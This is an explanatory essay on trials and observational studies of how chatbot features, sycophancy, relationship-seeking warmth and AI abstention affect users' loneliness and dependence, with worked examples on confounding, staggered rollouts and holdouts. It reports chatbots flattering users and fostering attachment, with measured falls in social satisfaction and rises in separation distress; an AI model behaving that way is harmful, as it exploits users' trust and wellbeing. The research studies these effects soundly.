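In a 28-day trial, Fang and colleagues, from MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each of 981 participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109 people. Participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes the trial as pre-registered and designed to identify the causal effects of such features.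 Shi and colleagues drew on this trial for their work on whom people prefer to confide in.

Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. In the latest version of their paper, Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned mode or conversation type on any of the four. But people who chose to use the chatbot for longer had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

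The first version, released in March 2025, gave readers a different impression. OpenAI wrote in its summary that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* added that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence, and that brief voice use seemed to make people feel better while longer daily use often did the opposite. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* led with the association between heavy use and loneliness, but noted that the research had not been peer reviewed and that Fang was wary of people reading the link as causal.

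Differences between conditions can easily appear by chance in a trial like this. Comparing two voice modes with text, and two conversation types with open-ended chat, on four outcomes takes 16 tests. If the features had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one test was significant at the usual 5% level.

The null result doesn't show that the features are harmless, though. Each mode had about 327 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and would often miss a smaller one. Adjusting for people's initial scores makes smaller differences easier to detect, but an effect of 0.1 standard deviations could still go unnoticed. Some harms may also take longer than four weeks to appear.

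The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month was better or worse than not using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group and reported no simple overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health.

### Why comparing heavy and light users is different

The trial randomly assigned participants to voice or text, but they chose how long to use ChatGPT. A comparison of heavy and light users is therefore observational, even within a randomised trial.

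Suppose a trial assigns 500 people to text and 500 to voice, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. In week two, something bad happens to 200 people in each group, such as losing a job. These people end the trial with a loneliness score of 55, and everyone else ends it with 40. They also use the chatbot more. In the text group, 70% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others. Voice is more fun, so in the voice group the shares are 90% and 40%. The table gives the average final scores.

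| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 50.5 (200 people) | 49 (300 people) |
| Light users | 43 (300 people) | 41.5 (200 people) |
| Everyone | 46 (500 people) | 46 (500 people) |

Heavy users are 7.5 points lonelier than light users in both groups, although use did them no harm. Controlling for loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for this, because the difficult period came later.

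Voice has no effect on loneliness in this example, but an analyst who controlled for the amount of use would also wrongly conclude that it protects people. Among both heavy and light users, the voice group is 1.5 points less lonely than the text group, only because voice changed who became a heavy user. It drew in more people who were doing fine, so a smaller share of its heavy users were having a bad time (60%, against 70% for text), and its remaining light users were also doing better on average. Only the bottom row compares the randomly assigned groups, and it correctly shows no difference.

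In early results from the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that voice was associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". This could be a real benefit, or it could arise in the same way as the 1.5 points in the example.

Heavy use may still be harmful. OpenAI said that the trial could not establish whether duration of use caused the outcomes. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to use ChatGPT for 5 or 60 minutes a day. Assigning people to voice because it makes them talk for longer would be a poor substitute, since a voice might also affect loneliness directly.

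### A small group of heavy users on the platform

Phang and colleagues also analysed real ChatGPT use, mainly in Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to the model. They built 25 automated classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name, and ran them on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text.

The researchers compared "power users" with a random sample of other voice mode users. People became power users if they were among the 1,000 who sent the most voice messages on any one day, and they then stayed in the group for the rest of the study. The study followed about 6,000 power users for three months. This selection rule makes changes over time hard to interpret. People join on an unusually busy day, so their use would tend to fall afterwards even if nothing about them or the chatbot had changed.

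Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, while a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. Power users had higher rates on every classifier. In a survey with 4,076 responses, they were slightly more likely than the comparison group to call ChatGPT a friend, though few people in either group did. They also reported slightly more distress when the model's voice or personality changed.

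These results describe who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT, but they don't explain why. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. This gap can't be taken as an effect of voice, because people who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak. When Fang and colleagues assigned the mode at random, they found no significant difference in the four outcomes. Their result doesn't contradict the platform data, since the two studies measured different things.

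The survey has its own selection problem because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the ChatGPT website. People who used ChatGPT only on a phone would never have seen it, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

Emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which also limits what a trial of ordinary users can find. If serious dependence mostly affects one user in a hundred, a trial of 981 people would include about ten such users, spread over nine groups, which is too few to study. OpenAI's platform has enough of them, and OpenAI also linked their conversations to internal user identifiers, which could in principle be matched to model versions.

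### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports a trial run between May and July 2026. Researchers at Stanford and two other universities randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices. The one-day group served as the control. The researchers asked it to abstain briefly, instead of not at all, so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

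The table gives the main effects on people's social lives in standard deviations of the initial scores. All effects except those in the last row are averages over the two weeks.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks' abstention | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | yes |
| Social support | 0.10 | yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 | yes |
| Satisfaction with social life | 0.14 | no (narrowly) |
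| Daily time spent socialising | 0.13 | no |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | yes |

An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small, equal to one point on a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the abstaining group would be less lonely than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if abstaining had no effect. The estimate is also imprecise, since its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01.

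According to the paper's abstract, abstaining increased the time people spent socialising, but this depends on the measure. The average increase over the two weeks could be due to chance. However, the gap between the groups grew significantly, by 0.024 standard deviations a day, or about a third of a standard deviation over the two weeks. Abstaining had no significant effect on working time, emotional state or general psychological well-being.

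Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection, and a fifth of participants said they had never used AI socially. The researchers suggest that AI replaces small requests for help that would otherwise lead to a chat with a relative or colleague. About 8% of the abstaining group's written comments described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If this explanation is right, a chatbot could make people lonelier by being useful, even without flattery or clinginess. A developer who scored each version only for those two behaviours would miss this effect.

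The researchers tested the explanation by estimating how much of the effect on loneliness came through changes in socialising. The results are consistent with the explanation, but they are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the trial randomised only abstention, not how much people socialised.

### Dropouts and expectations

More people finished the final survey in the abstaining group (86%) than in the control group (74%). A likely reason is the bonus, which was $80 for abstaining for two weeks and $5.71 for one day.

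The possible distortion can be roughly estimated. If abstaining does nothing, and anyone who would finish for the small bonus would also finish for the large one, then about 12 people in every 100 finish only when offered the large bonus. They make up about 14% of the finishers in the abstaining group. To create a gap of 0.10 standard deviations by themselves, they would have to become less lonely than the other finishers by more than 0.7 standard deviations, for reasons unrelated to the trial, which seems unlikely. Weaker selection could still have exaggerated a smaller real effect. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropout, which makes it less likely that the differences they had measured distorted the result.

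Participants' expectations are harder to rule out. People know whether they have given up AI for two weeks, and those who think AI is isolating may report feeling less lonely because they expect to. The control group's single day off reduces this problem only a little. The abstaining group didn't report better mood or well-being, as hopeful participants probably would have, so expectations may not explain the whole result. But people might especially expect loneliness and socialising to change, and participants reported both themselves.

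Of those in the abstaining group who finished, 81% abstained for the full two weeks, as far as the researchers could tell. If the others got no benefit, the effect among those who complied would be about −0.12. More may have broken the rule, because the extension couldn't detect other AI apps on participants' phones, and anyone who admitted using them would have lost the bonus.

The trial also enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who felt unable to cope without it would probably have refused, so the results may not apply to the most dependent users.

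### When the effect outlasts the treatment

Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the abstaining group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the effect had grown, because the confidence interval (about −0.30 to −0.03) includes the earlier estimate of −0.10. That estimate is also an average over the whole fortnight, so if the benefit had built up gradually, it would already have been above 0.10 by the end.

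The persistence has two possible explanations. The effects of abstaining may last, perhaps because people had got back into the habit of calling a friend. Or the treatment may never have fully ended, since the abstaining group reported using AI less than the controls at the follow-up, by 0.43 standard deviations for time spent. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, however, the groups did not differ significantly.

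The distributed-lag model helps separate these explanations. Let x_t be the cut in AI use in week t, where 1 means complete abstention. The effect on loneliness in week 4 is then

b_0·x_4 + b_1·x_3 + b_2·x_2 + b_3·x_1

with x_1 = x_2 = 1. Suppose only current use matters, so that every coefficient except b_0 is zero, and that b_0 = −0.10. If people kept their use a fifth below its old level after the trial, the effect in week 4 would be −0.02. That is just outside the confidence interval for the follow-up. Lower use alone is therefore a poor explanation unless the cut was larger than that, and some carry-over seems more likely than not. But with a result this imprecise and two self-reported measures, it's far from certain.

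Carry-over would matter for attributing harm to updates. If two weeks without AI still affects loneliness two weeks later, then two weeks on a harmful version might too, in which case its users wouldn't recover on the day of the rollback. But the trial only tested stopping AI use, and starting may not have an equal and opposite effect.

It also doesn't show how long the harm took to develop. The larger drop in loneliness among people with older accounts would fit a slow build-up over years of use. But the researchers didn't randomise when people opened their accounts, and early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in how they use it or how easily they can replace it with human company.

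### Using the trials to judge an update

Fang and colleagues' trial can show whether a design choice, such as text or voice, caused differences in outcome over four weeks. The abstention trial can show whether giving up AI assistants altogether changed loneliness, whichever versions people would otherwise have used in those months. Neither trial compares a model before and after an update.

Running the abstention trial twice, once before an update and once after, could help test the update's effect. If abstaining helped people more the second time, the update might have made the product more isolating. But this comparison requires subtracting one imprecise estimate from another. With 625 people in each trial, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.18 standard deviations, which is larger than the whole effect they found. Detecting an update that doubled the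 effect from 0.10 to 0.20 would require about 2,000 people in each trial. Differences between the people recruited in the two periods, or between the seasons, could still explain the result.

Randomly assigning people to the old or new version would avoid those problems and require far fewer participants. With the same precision per person, about 1,000 participants in a single trial would be enough to detect a difference of 0.10. Fang and colleagues' design would work for this if two snapshots replaced text and voice, but the researchers would need both versions running at the same time, or a way to change the suspected behaviour themselves.

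## Trials that vary how relationship-seeking or sycophantic the model is

Outside researchers can vary a suspected behaviour themselves by making one model warmer or more flattering for a randomly chosen group of people. Two trials have done this over several weeks, one varying friendliness and the other sycophancy.

### Friendliness in measured doses

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what they call *relationship-seeking* behaviour. A relationship-seeking model presents itself as humanlike, for example by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have lived through things. It also builds a relationship with the user by gradually disclosing more about itself and signalling that it is invested in them.

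A system prompt can ask for this behaviour, but users can talk a prompted model out of it, and "fairly warm" is hard to measure out. The team used a *steering vector* instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector v is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

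steered activations = original activations + λ·v

The multiplier λ sets how friendly the model is. At λ = 0 it behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it is much friendlier, and at λ = −1 it is cold and formal.

To find v, the researchers had language models write pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking ("warm") and one relationship-avoiding ("cold"). This gave them about 15,900 training examples. For any reply r, let

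g(r) = log [ P(r with d·v added) / P(r without it) ]

where P is the probability that the model writes that reply, and d is +1 or −1, picked at random. Training adjusts v to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ( d·β·[ g(warm) − g(cold) ] )

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the team set at 0.1, controls how far v may pull the model from its original behaviour. When d is +1, the quantity shrinks if adding v favours the warm reply over the cold one. When d is −1, it shrinks if subtracting v favours the cold reply over the warm one. The same vector can therefore make the model warmer or colder, and the model's own weights never change. The team trained 32 candidate vectors on two sizes of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published. They chose one for layer 31 of the larger model because it changed friendliness strongly without making the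 replies much less coherent.

They then had 297 people rate conversations at different values of λ to check the dose. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, while coherence showed no significant linear trend. In another test, a simulated user demanded a different style halfway through the conversation. The prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the steered ones by less than 0.25. That test used λ = ±1.5, a stronger dose than any in the main trials, so the weaker doses may be easier to override.

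### What a month of it did

The main trial ran in spring 2025 with 1,996 British adults. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), about 400 people per dose. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation, answered questions about attachment on Fridays, and filled in mental health and loneliness questionnaires before and after the month. About 91% finished, and dropout did not differ by group.

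Addiction researchers distinguish liking from wanting, because people sometimes go on wanting what they no longer enjoy. Liking here means ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was. The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, or how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones, averaged over the month where measurements were repeated. Ratings run from 0 to 100, and health scores are in standard deviations (SD).

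| Outcome | Warm minus cold | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Likeable | +5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpful | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 points | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 points | p < 0.001 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | −0.05 to 0.05 |
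| Social health | +0.04 SD | −0.02 to 0.10 |

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always make the model more appealing.

People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the start but only 4 points more engaging by the end, partly because they tired of the warm models and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. A developer who chooses between versions using a short A/B test, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update, could therefore overestimate how much people will keep enjoying the warmer one.

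Wanting grew, but the evidence for this is weaker. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, plus 0.6 points a week for each unit of λ (p = 0.045). The warm and cold doses are on average 1.5 units apart, so the gap in distress between them widened from roughly 5 points in week 1 to 7 in week 4. Most of the general rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model permanently. In earlier weeks, they knew they would talk to it again on Monday. Attachment may have grown over the month, or much of it may have formed early and become visible only at the end. Stopping a randomly chosen group of participants after two weeks would help to distinguish these possibilities.

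Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23% of them, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm model instead of a cold one (p = 0.025), and one more for every 11 who get a warm model and personal topics instead of a cold model and policy. But wanting rose in 68% of all participants, and liking tended to fall with warm models and rise with cold ones. A warm model could therefore produce extra "dependency" cases just by reducing liking, without making anyone want it more.

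The word is also strong for what the trial measured. Feeling sad on a Friday falls well short of what counts as problematic use in the review Dolan describes.

The results for health are more precise than those of most earlier trials. Based on the interval for emotional health, a month with a warm model instead of a cold one is unlikely to have changed the average person's score by more than 0.05 standard deviations. This doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people, or show how either model compares with using no chatbot.

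Discussing personal matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than debating policy did (0.06 SD). However, compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, and the policy debaters were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who had personal conversations may have missed a benefit they could have had from other topics, rather than being harmed directly. They are cautious about this because they did not assign people to the two groups at random.

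### Why dose and time need separate tests

A harm may need both a high dose and many repetitions. In this invented example, the numbers are average scores on a dependence scale.

| Dose | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| λ = 0 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| λ = 0.5 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

The scores follow the formula 20 + (t − 1)·(1 + 2λ), where t is the week. A trial that tested every dose for one week would show no difference, and researchers might conclude that warmth is harmless. A trial that tested only the warmest model for four weeks would show a rise of 6 points, but not how much of it came from warmth. Daily conversations with the ordinary model would have caused 3 of those points anyway. Only a trial that varies the dose and lasts four weeks can show that the extra warmth added the other 3.

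This could happen if people first have to form a habit. In week one, someone might enjoy the chatbot and still phone her sister. By week four, she might phone less often because she has already talked through her day with the chatbot, and only then begin to feel lonelier.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by running a second trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same five doses and answered a survey about a month later. Warmth had no detectable effect on their intention to seek AI companionship (1.3 points, p = 0.51), whereas it raised that intention by 5.8 points in the month-long trial. Repetition is a plausible explanation for the difference, but so is the timing of the surveys. People in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while any effect of the single session might have faded in the month before the survey.

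A cleaner design would randomly assign both the dose and the number of weeks, and survey some people as soon as they stop and others a month later. It would need many more participants, because five doses, four durations and two survey dates make 40 groups, and 2,000 people would give only 50 in each.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of sycophancy with 1,364 American adults. Some used no AI. The rest had twelve conversations with GPT-4o, which was prompted either to agree with them, to stay neutral or to challenge them. They chose from topics where the model's approval could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, the researchers also ran each reply through the model again to remove leftover flattery.

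People who used the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20, p = 0.022). They spent no less time with other people. They still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did (d = 0.19, p = 0.034). This difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like an immediate effect than a slow one.

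The effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though preregistered. The researchers' explanation is that sycophancy makes a chatbot seem almost as understanding as the people in someone's life. Participants in both groups felt better understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral version and by 0.13 with the sycophantic one. The smaller gap fits the fall in satisfaction, although the trial did not randomise how understood people felt.

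Neither trial found that the behaviour it varied affected emotional wellbeing, but both found that it made people more willing to turn to AI for company or advice. The feeling of being understood grew over three weeks in the sycophancy trial, fastest with the sycophantic version, but declined over four weeks in the relationship-seeking trial, fastest with the warm models. One possible reason is that Ibrahim and colleagues asked about each conversation, all of them on personal problems, while the other team asked about the whole week and half of its participants were debating policy.

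Sycophancy lowered social satisfaction, while warmth had no detectable effect on social health. These results also don't necessarily conflict, because the measures differ. The social health score combined loneliness with social connectedness, and a person can find conversations with friends less satisfying without having fewer friends or feeling lonelier.

### From a trial to an update

A dose-response curve could give a developer a rough estimate of the harm an update would do, even before release. The developer would first score the old and new versions for the behaviour, on the same scale as the trial. Kirk and colleagues did the scoring for 100 models, using GPT-4.1 to rate replies to 100 test prompts. The median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their steered model at λ = 0.28 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.39). The developer would then read the two outcomes off the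 curve and multiply the difference by the number of people exposed:

extra cases = N · [ f(λ_new) − f(λ_old) ]

where f(λ) is the share of people who have the outcome after four weeks at dose λ. Suppose a trial produced this curve for dependence (the numbers are invented):

| Dose | Dependent after four weeks |
|---|---|
| λ = −0.5 | 8% |
| λ = 0 | 10% |
| λ = 0.5 | 13% |
| λ = 1 | 11% |

An update moves the model from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.4. Linear interpolation between the second and third rows gives a rise in dependence from 10.6% to 12.4%. If a million people use the chatbot about as much as the trial's participants did, the update causes 18,000 extra cases. If the trial's results are consistent with a rise of anywhere from 1 to 5 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, the estimate ranges from 6,000 to 30,000, before counting any error in the behaviour scores.

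Because the curve bends, an update from λ = 0.5 to λ = 1 would reduce the number of cases by 20,000, even though it would change the model's behaviour more than the first update did. This is a problem for the distributed-lag model used earlier for Character.AI, which assumes a straight line and averages the score when several versions run at once. If half of users had λ = 0 and half had λ = 1, the average λ would be 0.5, which the curve links to 13% dependence, but the true figure would be 10.5%.

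The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- Equal scores have equal effects. An update that adds jokes and one that adds declarations of love might get the same score and affect people very differently.
- The product's users resemble the trial's participants. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night is a long way from ten minutes on weekdays.
- The effect lasts beyond four weeks. It might keep growing, level off or disappear, and the curve can't show which.
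- Switching to a new version has the same effect as starting with it. Each participant in the trial had one dose throughout, but an update changes a chatbot that people may have known for months.

Researchers could test the last assumption by moving half the participants to a different dose midway through the trial. The others are harder to check without data from the product.

For an update like the one in April 2025, the developer would need a dose-response curve for sycophancy, which nobody has published. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three styles rather than graded doses. A curve measured over four weeks would also not suit an update that lasted less than a week.

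### Objections and replies

Both teams paid volunteers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Mitchell and colleagues object that such trials depend on who is willing to take part, and that people may talk differently when they know researchers are recording them. Both teams' samples matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and Kirk and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for other characteristics, such as income and disability. They acknowledge that they studied the general population and that vulnerable users may be harmed more. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social networks were more affected, but this offers only limited reassurance because the trial covered just three weeks of supervised use.

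More basically, the schedule makes wanting hard to measure. Researchers told people when to talk and paid them to come back, so those who came to want the chatbot more could not show it by using it more. The relationship-seeking trial relied mostly on what people said they felt. To get round this, Kirk and colleagues offered participants a final chance to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time for no extra pay. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately. But the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly in how often they said goodbye, partly because many people also did so with the coldest model. A better test would let people use the chatbot freely for a week after the paid sessions ended and count how often they returned.

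The steering vector may also have changed more than friendliness. Kirk and colleagues ran the steered model on twelve standard benchmarks, and at the doses used in the trials most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the original model's. But sycophancy rose steadily with the dose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so some of the effects attributed to warmth could be effects of sycophancy. The researchers note that other work has also found that training a model to be warm makes it more sycophantic. If real updates change the two together, a dose that combines them may imitate an update fairly well, but a developer still couldn't learn from it which of the two to reduce. A trial could answer that by varying them separately, with one group getting a warm model that disagrees when it should.

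The sycophancy trial has a similar weakness. The sycophantic version gave more self-centred advice, which might have damaged people's relationships regardless of how understood they felt. Ibrahim and colleagues tested one form of this idea with another 1,099 people and found that a sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more. But that test used a single conversation, while the fall in satisfaction followed twelve. The researchers also leave open whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years, and finding out would take a much longer comparison.

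## Facebook's college rollout and two-year holdout: effects that appear late

The trials of warmth and sycophancy lasted no more than a month. Researchers have tracked the effects of changes to older digital products, such as Facebook, YouTube and the music service Pandora, for much longer. Some of those effects grew several times larger after the first month, and a few changed direction.

### One college at a time

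Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it admitted American colleges in stages, and students needed an email address from an admitted college to join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used this schedule to estimate Facebook's effect on students. They dated Facebook's arrival at each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of the site's front page, and matched the dates to 17 waves of a national student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008.

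This is difference-in-differences with several starting dates. In simplified form, the regression is

Y = college effect + survey-wave effect + β·F + controls

plus random error. Y is a student's score on an index of poor mental health, and F is 1 if the college had Facebook when the student answered and 0 if it didn't. The college effect absorbs lasting differences between colleges, and the wave effect absorbs anything that changed for all students at once. If the colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook, and its effect was the same everywhere and at all times, β is that effect.

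Facebook's arrival raised the index by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033). Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, which was 25% before. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the result is an average over users and non-users, but about 85% of students at colleges with access had joined by September 2005.

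The effect also grew with time. By early 2006, a first-year student at Harvard had spent one full semester at college with access to Facebook, and a final-year student more than three. Braghieri and colleagues found that students with more semesters of access had worse mental health. Five semesters raised the probability of being in therapy for depression by about 50%. In one version of this analysis, they compared only students at the same college who answered in the same survey wave, so a difference in trends between Harvard and other colleges can't explain the result. That version still assumes that the usual gap in mental health between younger and older students would have stayed the same without Facebook.

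### A comparison group that is still changing

Effects that grow over time bias the estimate from the regression above. Suppose Facebook reaches some colleges in semester 1 and others in semester 2. At each college, it raises a distress score by 2 points in its first semester there and 4 in its second, and nothing else changes.

| Semester | Early colleges | Late colleges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
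| 1 | 22 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 | 22 |

Between semesters 0 and 1, the early colleges rise by 2 points and the late ones don't change, which gives the correct effect of 2. Between semesters 1 and 2, the late colleges get Facebook and rise by 2, but the early colleges also rise by 2 because their effect is still growing. Using the early colleges as the comparison group therefore gives an effect of zero. The regression averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of 1 point, although the effect was never below 2.

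Econometricians have developed estimators that never use already exposed groups for comparison. Braghieri and colleagues tried four, and all showed an effect that grew after Facebook arrived, while the standard method showed a fairly flat one. But the comparison ends when the last group gets access. Although the survey continued until 2008, the researchers could use these estimators to track the effect for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived. A company that staggers an update over three months would have the same problem with a harm that takes six months to develop.

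Eckles (2023) raised a more basic objection in *thefacebook and mental health trends*. Facebook went to elite universities first and community colleges last, and students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health. That initial gap was about as large as the estimated effect. Subtracting it assumes that, without Facebook, both groups would have changed by the same number of points, but they might have changed by the same proportion. If a national trend had raised every college's depression rate by a tenth of its starting value, a rate of 30% would have risen by 3 points and a rate of 20% by only 2, even if Facebook had no effect.

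Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), and it loses statistical significance if either the first or the last group is left out. The authors replied that leaving out the first group could make the average effect look too small, because its students had been exposed longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles accepted this but was more concerned with whether the comparison was valid for any group of colleges. He also agreed that the drop could be due to chance. The study is still much better evidence than a national chart with a line marking Facebook's launch, but the effect is less certain than its standard error suggests.

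### Staggering a chatbot feature

Researchers could study a chatbot feature in the same way if a developer released it in some countries months before others. They would need the release dates and a survey that began before the first release. There would be far fewer countries than colleges, so one recession or election could distort the result. Countries might also get the feature late for reasons that themselves affect the outcome, such as stricter regulation. People still waiting for the feature could use a rival chatbot, whereas Facebook had few close substitutes in 2004.

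Low take-up would also make harm harder to detect. If the whole 0.085 came from the 85% of students who joined Facebook, the effect per user was 0.10. A chatbot feature that did the same harm to each user but reached only 10% of the population would shift the national average by 0.01, and detecting that reliably would take about 157,000 answers in each group. Surveying the chatbot's users would be more practical. Randomizing release dates would prevent bias from which users get the feature first.

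Early Facebook also had no feed of posts and no model that replied to users. Li and colleagues argue that research on social media shows which mechanisms to investigate in chatbots but doesn't establish that using a chatbot repeatedly has the same effects.

### One month and two years

A *holdout* is a random group of users a company keeps on the old version while others get the new one. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), online platforms usually test a feature for one or two weeks before launch. They also use holdouts to measure a team's work over 6 to 12 months.

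Facebook's best-known holdout lasted two years. Its feed ranks posts partly by how likely the user is to click or comment, and partly by quality terms, which push down material such as clickbait. Facebook gave a random group of users fewer of these terms. After one month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than others. If Facebook had judged by the first month, it would have concluded that the quality terms reduced activity.

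The one-month result comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later fall. If Facebook changed the rest of its ranking system during those two years, the fall may partly reflect how the missing terms worked alongside the newer ones.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives more examples, collected at a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

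| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | time spent fell | time spent up after a year |
| Pinterest added notification badges | daily users up 7% | daily users up 2.5% |

An experiment with Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests how a worse product can look better at first. When the experiment made search results less relevant, people put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Someone might likewise send a chatbot more messages because its answers have got worse.

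### How often the direction changes

Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and agreed that publications probably exaggerate them because they make interesting stories. Netflix researchers examined 200 tests and found that in 95% of them, the company would have made the same launch decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction.

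These findings are good evidence about ordinary product changes but weaker evidence about slow harms. A harm that takes six months to appear would not show up at two weeks or at two months, so the results at those two points would agree. Sigerson and colleagues also note that companies tend to stop tests early when the effect is very large, especially if it is bad. The experiments that continue for months are therefore an unrepresentative sample.

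Reversals were also more common for some kinds of change, including content quality, aggressive monetisation of games, and some pricing experiments. Making a chatbot more flattering resembles a change to content quality, since people may like the replies now and be worse off later. So a low rate of reversals across all tests wouldn't justify much confidence in a two-week test of flattery.

A short experiment can also get an effect's direction right but badly underestimate its size. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that varied how many ads almost 35 million Pandora listeners heard. The researchers kept each person in the same group for 21 months and assigned new listeners by the same random rule. People who heard more ads listened less, and this response was three times as strong in the long run as a one-month experiment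 would have suggested.

How long an experiment needs to run may depend on the outcome being measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening took over a year to stabilise but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

### Predicting the late outcome from an early one

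Companies rarely want to wait that long, so they use *surrogates*, early measurements that predict a later outcome. An analyst first uses past data to estimate h(s), the average late outcome among people with early measurement s. The analyst then runs a short experiment, predicts the late outcome for everyone in it, and compares the two groups:

estimated effect = E[h(S) | new version] − E[h(S) | old version]

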